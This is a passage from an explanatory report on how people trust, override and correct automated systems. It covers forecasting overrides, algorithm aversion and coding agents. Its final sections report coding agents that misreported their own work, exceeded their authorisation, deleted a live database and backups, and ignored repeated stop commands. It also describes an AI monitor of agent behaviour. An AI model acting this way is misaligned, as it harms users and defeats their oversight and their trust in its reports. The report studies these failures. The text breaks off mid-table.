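Trust(t) = φ₁ × Trust(t−1) + A₁ × Performance(t) + A₁φ₂ × Performance(t−1)

Here *t* is the current trial and *t*−1 the one before. The first term carries over part of the previous level of trust, and φ₁ sets how much. The second adds the effect of the plant's current performance, and the third adjusts for its performance on the previous trial. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) explains that Lee and Moray's model also accounted for whether a fault had occurred.

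Because trust carries over from one trial to the next, a fault continues to affect it after the machine has recovered. Suppose 60% carries over and a fault lowers trust by 20 points. If everything else returns to normal, trust is still 12 points below its earlier level on the next trial, then about 7, then about 4. Lee and Moray saw this kind of pattern, with the effects of a fault spread over several trials.

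Trust alone did not determine whether operators used the automation. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reported four experiments with the plant, including that first one. In the second, a model that combined operators' trust, their confidence in their own manual control and their individual biases explained 61% to 87% of the variation in how much they used the three automatic controllers. Operators generally left a controller on automatic when they trusted it more than themselves, and took over when they trusted themselves more.

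Trust scores alone predict use poorly, partly because use also depends on operators' confidence in themselves. Suppose a fault lowers two operators' trust in a pump from 80 to 65 on a 100-point scale. An operator whose self-confidence is 60 will probably leave the pump on automatic, while one whose self-confidence is 70 will probably switch it to manual, even though their trust scores are the same.

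Study 2 of Dietvorst and colleagues fits this account. Some participants earned a dollar for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, an easier target than the usual five. They were less likely to choose the model, apparently because the easier target made them more confident in themselves. They were about as confident in the model as other participants were.

In the fourth plant experiment, operators checked automation more often when they did not trust it. Lower trust can therefore lead an expert to keep using the system but watch it more closely, which may be a better response to an error than abandoning the system.

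### How far trust should fall after one failure

Lee and Moray's equation describes how people behave, so judging whether they overreact requires a separate standard for how they should behave. A simple standard is to count the system's successes and failures. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* and *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* both describe a model that represents trust with a Beta distribution, a common way to express uncertainty about a probability. In the model's simplest form, the user estimates the system's reliability as its successes so far divided by its total successes and failures.

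Suppose a nurse has seen a system give 18 right answers and 2 wrong ones. Her estimate of its accuracy is 18 ÷ 20, or 0.90. One more failure lowers it to 18 ÷ 21, or 0.86, and nine successes in a row bring it back to 27 ÷ 30, or 0.90. If she instead counts the new failure as five, her estimate falls to 18 ÷ 25, or 0.72, and it takes 45 successes in a row to bring it back to 63 ÷ 70, or 0.90.

| | Failure counts once | Failure counts five times |
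|---|---|---|
| Estimate before the failure | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Estimate after it | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Successes needed to return to 0.90 | 9 | 45 |

If the nurse is right 80% of the time on her own, the system is still more accurate than she is by the first estimate, but less accurate by the second. She would need to see another ten right answers just to bring the second estimate back up to 0.80. If she has stopped looking at the system's answers, her estimate will stay where it is. An employer could leave the system running in the background and show her the results later. This is a reasonable proposal, but the model only suggests that it could help.

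*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* concludes from earlier experiments that a failure changes trust much more than a success does. However, a large drop in trust after a failure is not always an overreaction.

The failure might mean that the system has changed. If a supplier has just replaced the software, the nurse's 20 earlier observations are weak evidence about the new version. She might count them as only two, with 1.8 successes and 0.2 failures. Her estimate is still 0.90, but one failure now lowers it to 1.8 ÷ 3, or 0.60. A database fault like the one in Allegheny County would justify a similar discount, because a tool's record with complete data is a poor guide to how it performs when data is missing.

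A nurse may still think the system is right 86% of the time but check every reassuring prediction herself, because a mistaken one could kill a patient. Researchers who record only that she overrides the system more often cannot tell whether she has misjudged its reliability or is weighing the consequences of an error.

### Which errors do the most damage

The two models give different weight to early and late errors. In simple counting, order doesn't affect the final estimate, since 18 successes and 3 failures give 0.86 in any sequence. But an early failure lowers the estimate more at the time, because the user has seen few other results. Someone who sees an error in her first week might give up on a system that she would have kept if the error had come after a good month. In Lee and Moray's equation, the influence of older trials fades, so a recent failure affects current trust more than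 an old one.

Research on how trust develops has not settled the question either. Muir and Moray reported in 1996 that trust in machines starts as faith and only later comes to depend on the machine's record. If so, early errors might have a special effect, because they would come before the user had much of a record to go on. But when Lee, Yamani and colleagues repeated the study with undergraduates (*Revisiting human-machine trust*, 2021), they found that faith was not the best predictor of trust.

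Better evidence suggests that failures on easy tasks are especially damaging. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson reported in 2006 that such failures undermine trust in automated aids. Muir and Moray found that any sign of incompetence in the automation reduced trust, even when it did not affect the whole system's performance. A user might reason that a system that gets an easy case wrong cannot be good at hard ones. This reasoning works fairly well for judging colleagues, but the tasks that are hard for AI systems often differ from those that are hard for people, as they did for the algorithm in the Ohio nursing experiment.

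An expert could avoid this mistake by keeping a separate count for each type of case. A nurse who sees a system misread the records of patients on dialysis could stop relying on it for them and continue to use it for everyone else. She needs to know what the failures have in common, which her training might help her work out.

The type of task may also matter. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) notes that earlier research found people more reluctant to use algorithms for subjective tasks and for high-risk decisions. It also lists letting users adjust an algorithm's output as one possible remedy.

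### False alarms and misses

Some systems alert the user only when they detect a problem, such as a patient who is about to deteriorate. An expert relies on such a system when she responds to an alert, and also when she attends to other work because there is no alert. False alarms give her a reason to doubt the alerts, while missed cases give her a reason to doubt that all is well when there is no alert.

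Suppose a hospital system monitors 1,000 patients, of whom 20 deteriorate. It raises an alert for 18 of those 20 and for 90 patients who are fine, so only 18 of the 108 alerts, or 17%, are correct. It raises no alert for the other 892 patients, of whom 890, or 99.8%, are fine. A nurse would be right to expect most alerts to be false and also to feel reassured when there is no alert, so a single score for trust in this system would mean very little.

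Nurses will probably notice false alarms more than misses. They discover a false alarm within minutes, when they go to the patient and find nothing wrong. A miss shows only when the patient gets worse, and even then someone has to realise that the system should have warned them. In this example, a nurse could see dozens of false alarms without seeing a miss. If she starts answering alerts more slowly, she is responding to real evidence, but the delay also affects the 18 patients who need her.

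Bliss, Dunn and Fuller found in 1995 that people tended to respond more slowly to warnings after false alarms. Gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted this effect. Colleagues' claims about a system can therefore change how people use it, even if the claims are false.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), a review of 140 studies, reported that frequent false alarms also gave clinicians more checking to do. Raising the threshold for an alert would reduce this work, but the system would then miss more patients. If the hospital in the example halved its false alarms this way but missed four patients instead of two, the alerts would look much better to nurses because 16 of 61 would be correct.

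### Clinicians who saw repeated errors

*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) describes an experiment on how clinicians respond when a system keeps making mistakes. Fifty-nine registered nurses and nine physicians each read 21 short fictional cases with a diagnosis and recommendation written by a language model. Ten of the recommendations were correct, and the researchers had deliberately made the other 11 wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated their trust in it, then learned whether it was correct.

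Participants rejected 16% of the correct recommendations. They accepted 50% of the wrong ones, even though, before they knew the answers, they trusted these less than the correct ones by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale.

The clinicians made the right decision 66% of the time. Accepting every recommendation would have been right 48% of the time and rejecting every one 52%, so their judgement added a good deal. Overreliance was still a bigger problem than underreliance, as they accepted 374 wrong recommendations and rejected 112 correct ones.

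Their trust fell only slightly as the errors accumulated, by the equivalent of about half a point on average over the whole session. The decline appeared in only one of the two sets of cases. Someone who counted successes and failures would have finished with a reliability estimate of 10 ÷ 21, or 0.48. Trust ratings are not directly comparable to reliability estimates, but the small decline does not look like an overreaction.

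Trust also carried over from one case to the next. When a participant's trust in one recommendation was a point higher, her trust in the next tended to be about 0.27 points higher. This resembles the carry-over in Lee and Moray's equation, though the analysis was exploratory and cannot show that one rating caused the next.

This was a small pilot study. Its participants came from a paid online panel, which relied on them to report whether they were nurses or physicians. They played for points, and no patient could be harmed. The system was wrong half the time, and few hospitals would use one like that. The researchers also counted 50 missing decisions as rejections, so participants may have actively rejected less advice than the figures suggest.

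### From lay participants to experts

The clinicians behaved differently from Dietvorst's participants, and the differences matter for most workplaces. A nurse or a call worker usually judges each piece of advice separately, and her employer may not let her switch the system off. If she loses trust in it, she may override it more often or check its answers more carefully. An experiment that offers only a choice between always using an algorithm and never using it cannot measure either response.

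Dietvorst's participants were wrong to go back to their own forecasts, because the model was more accurate than they were. But experts may be more accurate than the system, at least on some cases. If a nurse is right 90% of the time and discovers that a system she thought was 95% reliable is really 85% reliable, she should give her own judgement more weight. An employer who sees her do this can't distinguish it from algorithm aversion without knowing how accurate both she and the system are.

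Experts' self-confidence could make them quicker to take over after an error. Lee and Moray's results suggest that more self-confident people switch to manual control after a smaller drop in trust, and the professionals Logg studied gave little weight to advice even before seeing a mistake. Taking over will help if a confident expert is more accurate than the system, but it will lead to more mistakes if she only believes she is.

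There is little evidence on what working professionals do in the weeks after a serious error. Of the 140 healthcare studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed, only 57 measured trust, and 41 of those relied on self-reports. Most of the 140 assessed performance on short-term tasks. To find out whether an error leads to lasting underreliance, a hospital would have to compare how often nurses rejected correct advice before the error with how often they rejected it in the months afterward.

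## Letting experts change or reject the advice

The simplest way to give experts control over a system that makes mistakes is to let them accept, change or reject its recommendations. In experiments, lay people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could alter its forecasts even slightly. It is less clear whether professionals' changes improve the results. Letting buyers overrule software raised profits by about 5% in one field experiment and lowered them by almost 6% in another.

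### A small power to adjust

The participants in the 2015 algorithm aversion experiments had to accept all of a model's forecasts or none. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey) relaxed that rule. In Study 1, 288 people in a university laboratory predicted how 20 real high school students had ranked on a maths test. They knew the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some still had to accept all of its forecasts or none. Others could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, or replace any 10 of the 20.

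Study 2 used the airline passenger task with 1,040 online participants. Study 3 used the test scores again, with 816 online participants, and varied how far they could change each forecast.

| Permitted change | Chose the model, Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% | 47% |
| Each forecast, by up to 10 places | 76% | – | 71% |
| Each forecast, by up to 5 places | – | 75% | 71% |
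| Each forecast, by up to 2 places | – | – | 68% |
| Any 10 of the 20 forecasts, by any amount | 73% | 77% | – |

The size of the permitted change made no detectable difference. People also changed the forecasts by less than they were allowed to. In Study 3, those with a limit of 10 percentiles moved the forecasts by 5 on average, and those with a limit of 2 moved them by 1.3.

Participants who could adjust each forecast within a limit made more accurate predictions than those who could not, though in Study 2 the difference could have been due to chance. They did better because more of them used the model, even though their adjustments often made its forecasts worse. In Study 2, people who could replace any 10 forecasts made larger changes and were no more accurate than people who could change nothing.

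In Study 4, which tested how people respond to seeing errors, 818 online participants made ten forecasts with an assigned method, learned their average error and then chose a method for ten more. Only those who had to use the model's forecasts unchanged became less satisfied with their method and less confident in it, even though they had been at least as accurate as the others. Of the people who had been able to adjust the model, 30% then chose to use it without adjustments, compared with 12% of those who had not been able to adjust it.

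### Whether the control is an illusion

If a model's forecasts typically miss by 17.5 percentiles, a person allowed to adjust each one by up to 2 percentiles can remove at most about a ninth of a typical error. An employer could offer staff such token control to get them to accept a system they should doubt.

The researchers told participants the limit and made them type it out, so no one was deceived about it. Participants who used the model also made more accurate forecasts. In the second round of Study 4, people who relied on their own forecasts missed by 24.5 percentiles on average, compared with 18.2 for those who used the model unchanged and 17.9 for those who adjusted it within the limit. Participants chose their own methods, so careful people may have favored the model. But those randomly assigned to be offered limited adjustment also did better than those offered unlimited adjustment.

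The objection is stronger when an expert's system develops a fault. Allegheny's call workers could disregard a faulty score entirely, and a tight limit on changes would have prevented that. The steadier confidence in Study 4 could also do harm if it kept an expert from doubting a broken system.

More frequent use of the advice is therefore poor evidence that an expert has control. Better evidence would be that she can change a seriously wrong answer and that results improve when she does. Dietvorst and colleagues did not test professionals and called for research on them.

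### Overrides at work

Several field studies have measured what professionals do when they can change or reject a system's advice. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) reports on about 66,000 sales forecasts collected from three manufacturers and a retailer. Software predicted each product's sales from past sales, and staff could change the prediction, usually at a meeting with colleagues from sales, marketing and production. The study compared both versions with actual sales to measure their errors.

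*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports a trial at a US car parts retailer. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), a tool flagged underperforming products for removal, but buyers could keep them. For 12 months the company followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in others chosen at random. The trial covered more than 30,000 products.

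*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) describes a newer experiment at a chain selling spare parts for cars, where an algorithm used sales forecasts to decide how much stock to hold. This time, buyers could change the forecasts, but the algorithm still calculated the stock. The researchers compared the resulting profits with those from full automation.

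*Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) examined clearance sales at the fashion retailer Zara. Each week, software recommended prices to maximize revenue, and each country's manager could set different ones. The software had raised clearance revenue by 5.8% in a 2008 pilot in two countries, but when Zara introduced it more widely, managers followed it less than the company had expected. The figures below come from the winter 2010 sales in 56 countries.

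| Setting | Share of advice changed or rejected | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Three manufacturers, sales forecasts | 61%, 63% and 92% | Average error of the changed forecasts fell by 3.6 percentage points |
| Retailer, sales forecasts | 8% and 14% in two product groups | Error rose from 32% to 65% after increases, fell from 41% to 29% after reductions |
| Car-parts retailer, product removals | More than half | Profit 5.77% lower |
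| Car-parts chain, forecasts for stocking | 72% to 82% of products in the groups reported | Profit 4.92% higher |
| Zara, clearance prices | 39% where Zara owned the stores, 54% in franchises | Not measured for individual overrides |

The share of advice that people changed is a poor guide to how the changes affected results. The two car-parts experiments may have had opposite results because buyers in the newer one corrected a forecast and left the stocking calculation to the algorithm, while buyers in the earlier one overturned the algorithm's final decision. But the experiments also differed in other ways, and nobody has compared the two kinds of control directly.

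An expert may override advice because she has information the system lacks, because she wants a different result, or because she is reacting to an earlier error. Each motive should produce a different pattern in the records.

### Overrides based on extra information

The car-parts buyers who lowered profits overall still raised them by more than 23% on products that were new to the market. New parts have no sales history for an algorithm to learn from, but the buyers could ask suppliers. While a car is under warranty, its owner gets replacement parts through a dealership, which buys them from the original manufacturer, so the manufacturer sees early demand that the retailer does not. Buyers told the researchers they talked to suppliers about this all the time. Profits fell overall because most parts were no longer new.

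Forecast accuracy followed a similar pattern in the 2025 experiment. The buyers' changes cut the average squared error by more than half on new products but made almost no difference on established ones.

Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele describe a test for useful information in the paper's web appendix. Let ε be the algorithm's error and η the buyer's change to the forecast. The variance of the final error is then

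var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η)

The buyer's changes add variation of their own, var(η). They reduce the total variance only if they tend to offset the algorithm's errors strongly enough that the covariance between the two is below −½ var(η). In this experiment var(η) was 2,361 and the covariance was −2,065, so the changes reduced the variance by about 1,768. An expert with real information can still make forecasts worse if she applies it so erratically that the variation she adds outweighs the error she removes.

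The 10% of products with the highest margins accounted for about two-thirds of the net gain, and changes to some low-margin products reduced profits. Buyers may have taken more care where more money was at stake.

The size of a change is another clue to whether it will help. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, report that large changes to sales forecasts tended to improve accuracy, while small ones made little difference or did harm. They suggest that planners make large changes only with good reason, because doing so risks their reputations. Direction also mattered. At the manufacturers, lowering forecasts cut the average error from 47% to 27%, but raising them increased it from 29% to 40%, and about a third of the raised forecasts should have been lowered instead. Planners seem to have been too optimistic about promotions, perhaps because their colleagues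 in sales were.

Later evidence is less favorable to planners. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Planners' changes typically improved accuracy and bias for only slightly more than half of the products, and there was little evidence that planners made good use of information the algorithm lacked.

Uncertainty is a good reason for an expert to override the algorithm only if she has some way of reducing it. In experiments that Chicago Booth describes, people became more likely to prefer their own predictions as outcomes became harder to predict, even though the algorithm was following the best possible strategy. By contrast, *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* reports that managers at a large retailer could improve forecasts when past data was scarce or conditions were uncertain.

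### Overrides that serve another goal

In the four-company study, the retailer's forecasters doubled the average error when they raised the software's forecasts. Fildes and Goodwin found that they were often trying to keep the shop from running out of stock rather than predict the most likely sales. If the software predicted 500 units, for example, a forecaster might enter 550. By that standard, a forecast that turned out too high could be a success. But the forecasters had never decided how much risk of running out was acceptable, and colleagues could easily mistake their figures for expected sales.

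At Zara, managers were used to cutting prices until the stock was gone. They usually aimed to sell at least 90% of it, although leaving some unsold can bring in more revenue. In a given week, the software recommended a median price cut of zero, while managers made a median cut of about 20%. Where Zara owned the stores, the chance that managers would override the software rose by about 0.9 percentage points for each extra week a group of garments would take to sell out.

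Zara paid its managers in proportion to revenue, so their bonuses gave them no reason to put clearing stock ahead of revenue. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca attribute the overrides partly to habit, and to reports that displayed stock and sales speed more prominently than revenue. By contrast, *Ordering behavior in retail stores and implications for automated replenishment* (2010) notes that store managers may reject a system's proposed orders if their incentives conflict with its aim of minimising costs.

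Some experts regularly override a system in the same direction to account for something it does not measure, such as unsold stock. These overrides make results worse by the system's measure but may improve them by the expert's. For example, a transport planner who rejects an efficient plan to spare a colleague a bad shift has a different goal from the system's and has not made a forecasting mistake. Her employer has to decide whether it shares her goal. If it does, it can build the goal into the system so that she does not need to override every plan.

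### Overrides that react to an error

An expert who has just seen a bad error may reject the next recommendation without any new reason to doubt it. Petropoulos, Fildes and Goodwin (2016), in *Do ‘big losses’ in judgmental adjustments to statistical forecasts affect experts’ behaviour?*, offer a way to measure this. They were interested in planners whose own change to a forecast had backfired, but the method would also work after a system's error. They score each change as

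β = (expert's forecast − system's forecast) ÷ (actual sales − system's forecast)

Suppose the system predicts 100 sales and the shop sells 140. A planner who changed the forecast to 120 removed half of the error, so β is 0.5. If she changed it to 90, she moved it in the wrong direction, and β is −0.25. A perfect correction has a β of 1, and the researchers call any β below −1 or above 3 a big loss.

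They expected planners to make unusually large changes right after a big loss, in the direction of the latest error. For example, if sales came in far above the forecast by chance, a planner might still raise the next forecast sharply. Such reactive overrides would cluster after errors and do little to improve results. But if the error revealed a lasting weakness in the system, rejecting its advice on similar cases will improve results, and the improvement will be visible in the records.

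The four-company data offers a limited check. At the manufacturers, 33% of the changes planners made in the period after a wrong-direction change also went in the wrong direction, compared with 32% of all changes. For increases, the figures were 43% and 34%. Planners apparently did not become more accurate after a mistake, though some products may have been harder to predict. None of the studies in the table above tracked how overrides changed after a particular system error, so they cannot show how common this motive is.

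| Reason for the override | When it occurs | Effect on results |
|---|---|---|
| Extra information | When the system has little data, or before an event it does not know about | Better by the system's own measure |
| Another goal | Steadily, and mostly in one direction | Worse by the system's measure, perhaps better by the expert's |
| Reaction to an error | Soon after the error, then less often | Little or no improvement, unless the error revealed a lasting fault |

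Real records will be harder to interpret, because an override can have two motives or hardly any. Fildes and Goodwin saw many tiny changes that seemed to show only that the forecaster was still doing her job. A consultant told them that people at review meetings changed more of the early forecasts and accepted the later ones with little scrutiny as they tired. Records can also miss overrides made by delaying an action. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) found that store managers delayed orders the system had recommended and rushed to place orders when it had recommended none.

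### What a falling override rate means

Experts' overrides can start to do more harm than good even as the override rate falls, and employers may take the falling rate as a sign that staff have come to trust the system again. Suppose an expert handles 100 yes-or-no cases and overrides 20 recommendations, correcting 14 wrong answers and spoiling 6 right ones, for a net gain of 8 right answers. A year later, she overrides only 10 recommendations in another 100 cases, correcting 4 and spoiling 6, for a net loss of 2.

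The override rate can fall because the system has improved or because people are too busy to check its advice. Zara's franchise managers overrode slightly less often when they had more prices to set, while managers of Zara's own stores did so more often. The retailer in the four-company study probably changed few forecasts because four people had to handle more than 26,000 each week.

To judge overrides, an employer has to know what would have happened without them. This is easy for sales forecasts, because both the original and the changed forecast can be compared with actual sales. It is harder for prices, because a shop that charges €15 never learns what it would have earned at €20. The car-parts retailer solved this problem by ignoring overrides in randomly chosen stores. A hospital could not ignore a nurse's warnings at random, but it could ask independent clinicians to review a sample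 of the cases where she overrode the system. Their opinions would be weaker evidence than a trial, but better than a count of overrides.

### Limits, reasons and feedback

Limiting the size of changes worked well for lay people using a model that was better than they were, but it could backfire with professionals. In the four companies, large changes were the useful ones, and a tight limit would block them while allowing small changes that achieve little. Dietvorst and colleagues recognised this problem and suggested that experts with important extra information might do better with a limited number of changes of any size. That would make an expert save her changes for the cases she feels surest about. However, it did not reliably improve accuracy in their experiments, and an expert using a system with a widespread fault would soon run out of changes.

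Another option is to correct experts' changes afterwards. In the 2025 analysis of 147,000 forecasts, a procedure for removing bias from planners' adjusted forecasts improved them. For instance, if a planner's increases are usually twice as large as they should be, software could halve them. The planner would need to know, because otherwise she might enter larger increases to compensate.

Fildes and Goodwin recommend that nobody change a forecast without recording an explicit reason. In their survey of 149 forecasters, 69% of companies claimed to do this, but none of the four companies they observed did it effectively. A recorded reason would help an employer tell whether the expert had extra information or was pursuing another goal. It would not prove that the override was justified, because people readily invent explanations for random movements in sales. An entry such as "supplier expects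 a shortage in March" is more useful than "forecast looks low", because someone can check it in April. The requirement also makes overriding more work, which could discourage good overrides along with bad ones, though none of these studies tested this.

Giving managers feedback on their results had mixed effects on how often they followed the software's advice. In 2011 Zara began showing managers how much revenue they had earned relative to the value of their initial stock, which had no clear effect. In 2012 it added each manager's own figure from the year before. The rate at which franchise managers followed the advice then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to managers of Zara's own stores. The change was largest among managers who had followed the advice least. Zara introduced the new feedback everywhere at once, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would provide.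 Revenue also improved between 2010 and 2013, but other things may have caused that.

Zara's managers got feedback on their sales, but not on whether their overrides had helped. Even direct feedback may not stop harmful overrides. In a 1995 experiment by Lim and O'Connor, cited by Fildes and colleagues, people kept adjusting forecasts although a display showed that the adjustments were reducing accuracy and costing them money. Feedback on only the latest override could also provoke a new overreaction, since one result depends heavily on chance. Results averaged over many similar cases would be more reliable. They could show a car-parts buyer that her overrides earned money on new products and lost it on old ones, but none of these studies tested feedback that specific.

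## Correcting or stopping an agent and restoring its work

When an agent has already edited a programmer's files, she has to tell it what it got wrong, and sometimes also stop it and undo its changes. By contrast, a buyer who changes a sales forecast does so before anyone orders the stock.

Most errors only need to be corrected. Across more than 20,000 recorded sessions with coding agents, about nine in ten errors took extra effort from developers and reduced their trust but did not damage their projects. The rest can be much harder to deal with. In a study of 30 incidents in which people lost control of an agent, more than half of them noticed only after the damage was done, and after stopping the agent they were often unsure what it had done.

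### Developers who push back

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 sessions that developers had recorded and made public between September 2024 and April 2026. In some sessions the agent worked inside the developer's code editor, and in others the developer directed it by typing commands in a terminal. A language model searched the transcripts for episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. A second pass removed episodes that the transcripts did not support, leaving 16,118. Two researchers checked 200 of these and judged 93% genuine.

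The agent had broken an explicit instruction in 38% of the episodes, misread what the developer wanted in 27%, and misreported its own work in 23%, for instance by saying that a feature worked when it did not. Some episodes involved more than one problem.

In 90.5% of episodes, the only harm was the developer's wasted effort and lost trust. In another 8.4%, the agent did damage that was easy to reverse, such as breaking a working program. Only 11 episodes involved damage that was hard to reverse. In most of those, the agent had exceeded what the developer authorised, for example by finalising a software release without asking or deleting unsaved work.

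The 90.5% figure is less precise than it looks. The model's severity ratings matched expert ratings in only 64% of 100 episodes, and the experts agreed with each other on 71%. The transcripts also end with the session, so if a developer discovers a week later that the agent corrupted a file, the study has no record of the damage.

Tang and colleagues could see a resolution in only 1,504 episodes (9.33%). In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back. The developer took over in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself in 2.99%.

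The other 90.67% of problems did not necessarily go unsolved. Developers complain when something is broken but seldom tell an agent that it now works, and usually just move on to the next request. The study shows that developers do a lot of correcting, but the 91.49% figure also partly reflects the method, since an episode was included only if the developer had objected or corrected something. The study left out cases where an agent repaired its own mistake before the developer commented, so it cannot show how often agents recover without developers' help.

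A correction may not last, either. After a session with an episode of this kind, the next session on the same project had a 52% chance of containing one too, compared with 34% after a session without any. Some projects are probably harder for agents, which would produce the same pattern even if every correction worked.

### Fixes that leave no trace in the conversation

A developer who sees a wrong line of code can retype, delete or undo it without messaging the agent. Tang and colleagues worked from conversations, so they missed these fixes and probably underestimated how often developers take over.

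Developers are less likely to mention some kinds of error than others. If an agent ignores an instruction, the developer has a reason to say so, because it may do the same again. If it types a plus sign instead of a minus, she can fix the sign faster than she can describe the problem. Developers reported taking over most often when the agent had done more than they asked, in 13% of the resolved episodes. Tang and colleagues suggest that clicking undo is easier than explaining which changes to reverse.

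Records of the code capture some of what the conversations miss. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had installed a program that tracks whether a person or an agent wrote each line. Tang and colleagues had used an earlier release of the same collection. Of the code that agents produced, 59.4% survived into the version the developer saved, and people deleted another 29.8%. Not all of the deleted code was wrong, since developers also try out ideas and drop them, but the deletions show how much correction can happen outside the conversation.

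Keeping more of an agent's code does not mean that the code has fewer errors. Users kept 65.0% of the agent's code in sessions where agents wrote nearly all of the code, compared with 55.9% in sessions where people and agents both contributed. Baumann and colleagues note that the code may have been better or that users may have checked it less. An automatic scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines in the first group and 0.15 in the second, which fits the explanation that users checked less, although the two groups may also have been writing different kinds of software.

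### What makes a correction work

Conversations with a chatbot that takes no actions are a useful comparison because the user can retry without first repairing anything. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 249,834 conversations on the Claude.ai website and left out Anthropic's agent products. About half of the conversations contained a misunderstanding, a wrong answer or some other obstacle, and users actively tried to recover in 78.7% of those.

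Direct repairs, such as supplying missing material or pointing out the mistake, led to a productive outcome 61.8% of the time. Correcting a factual error did so 76.8% of the time. Rewording the request was more likely than other responses to bring no progress. Many people who reword may not know what went wrong, so this does not prove that they should switch to direct repair. But it suggests that expertise might help by letting people name the mistake and tell the system what to change. Someone who knows only that the result looks odd can do little except ask again.

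Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined whether people who know more about a task recover more often. It covers about 400,000 sessions with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at that task on a five-point scale from novice to expert, so an experienced engineer asking her first question about an unfamiliar programming language would count as a beginner.

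Anthropic picked out the sessions that had problems, such as an error, a failed test or a frustrated user. It called a session a verified success if the user appeared to have achieved their goal and there was firm evidence for it, such as passing tests. It counted a session as abandoned if it failed without producing any code.

| Sessions that hit trouble | Rated novice | Rated expert |
|---|---|---|
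| Verified success | 4% | 15% |
| At least partial success | 60% | 80–81% |
| Abandoned | 19% | 5–7% |

In the last column, the range for partial success covers intermediate to expert users, and the range for abandonment covers everyone above novice. Most of the benefit on these two measures therefore came from a working grasp of the task, and deeper expertise added little. The comparison adjusted for the kind of work, its estimated value, its subject, the month and whether the user worked in software.

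Even after the adjustment, part of the gap between novices and experts may come from how expertise was rated. The model's expertise ratings took into account whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user, and what the user asked the agent to verify. A user who spots the agent's mistake and demands a test is therefore more likely to receive a high rating, and if the test passes, the session is also more likely to count as a verified success. Anthropic did not measure expertise independently, for example with a skills test. The abandonment figures depend less on what the user chose to verify, so they are somewhat better evidence that people who understand the task are more likely to keep going.

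Companies can also automate some corrections. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta in which a second model regularly reads the record of a coding agent's actions. If it detects a problem, such as an endless loop or an ignored instruction, it inserts advice into the agent's conversation. In a 15-day trial, Meta switched the system on for half of its live traffic, and engineers in that half stepped in 4.2% less often per session.

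The study also reports that agents recovered in 91% of the sessions in which they received advice once. That figure has no comparison group, and some of the agents would have recovered anyway. In a separate comparison, the second model detected misbehavior in 15.1% of its checks when it gave advice and 18.6% when it only watched. In a sample of agents that did not recover, the most common reason was that they ignored the advice.

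Interventions did fall, but only slightly, and Nanda and colleagues did not measure whether the finished code was any better. The engineer also does not see the advice. She may welcome having less to correct, but if she never learns that the agent strayed, she has no reason to check that part of its work more carefully.

### Too late to stop

Developers correct agents far more often than they interrupt them. In the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, users interrupted 4.5% of the agent's turns and pushed back after 45.7%. This may be partly because the median turn lasted about 20 seconds, so the agent had often finished before the developer had read enough to object.

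An agent can do serious damage within seconds. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 publicly documented incidents by how the interaction between people and the system failed. In one, a coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. In another, a director of AI alignment at Meta saw an agent deleting emails from her inbox and repeatedly told it from her phone to stop, but it did not. By the time she reached her computer and shut the program down, she had lost more than 200 emails.

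These two incidents call for different remedies. The company that lost its database needed a check before the deletion or a backup that the agent could not reach, because nobody could have pressed a stop button in time. The Meta director had time, and a stop command that worked from her phone would have saved some of her emails.

Wang and colleagues counted 60 incidents in which people could see the failure but had no real chance to prevent its effects, and 54 of those involved highly autonomous systems. In 42 incidents, someone tried and failed to stop the system or hand the task to a person. Reported cases favor dramatic failures, so these counts don't show how often attempts to stop a system fail in ordinary use. About two-thirds of the 695 incidents involved less autonomous systems, including chatbots.

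### The limits people thought they had set

People usually let an agent work unsupervised because they believe something will keep it within limits. In *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, Yan (2026) studied what they were relying on when those limits failed. Yan reconstructed 30 episodes from problem reports that users of three coding agents (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI) posted on GitHub, a code-sharing website.

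Yan uses the term *perceived control contract* for the boundary a person relies on when she lets an agent continue without asking her again. It might come from a setting, the product's documentation, an instruction she wrote or the way the agent has behaved so far. Software can enforce a setting regardless of the model's output, but a written instruction works only if the model follows it, and past behavior doesn't guarantee future behavior. When a session has several of these, people tend to treat them as a single boundary.

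A gap is the difference between the boundary the person relied on and what the software enforced. Yan sorted the gaps into four kinds.

| Kind of gap | Episodes | Example from the user's side |
|---|---|---|
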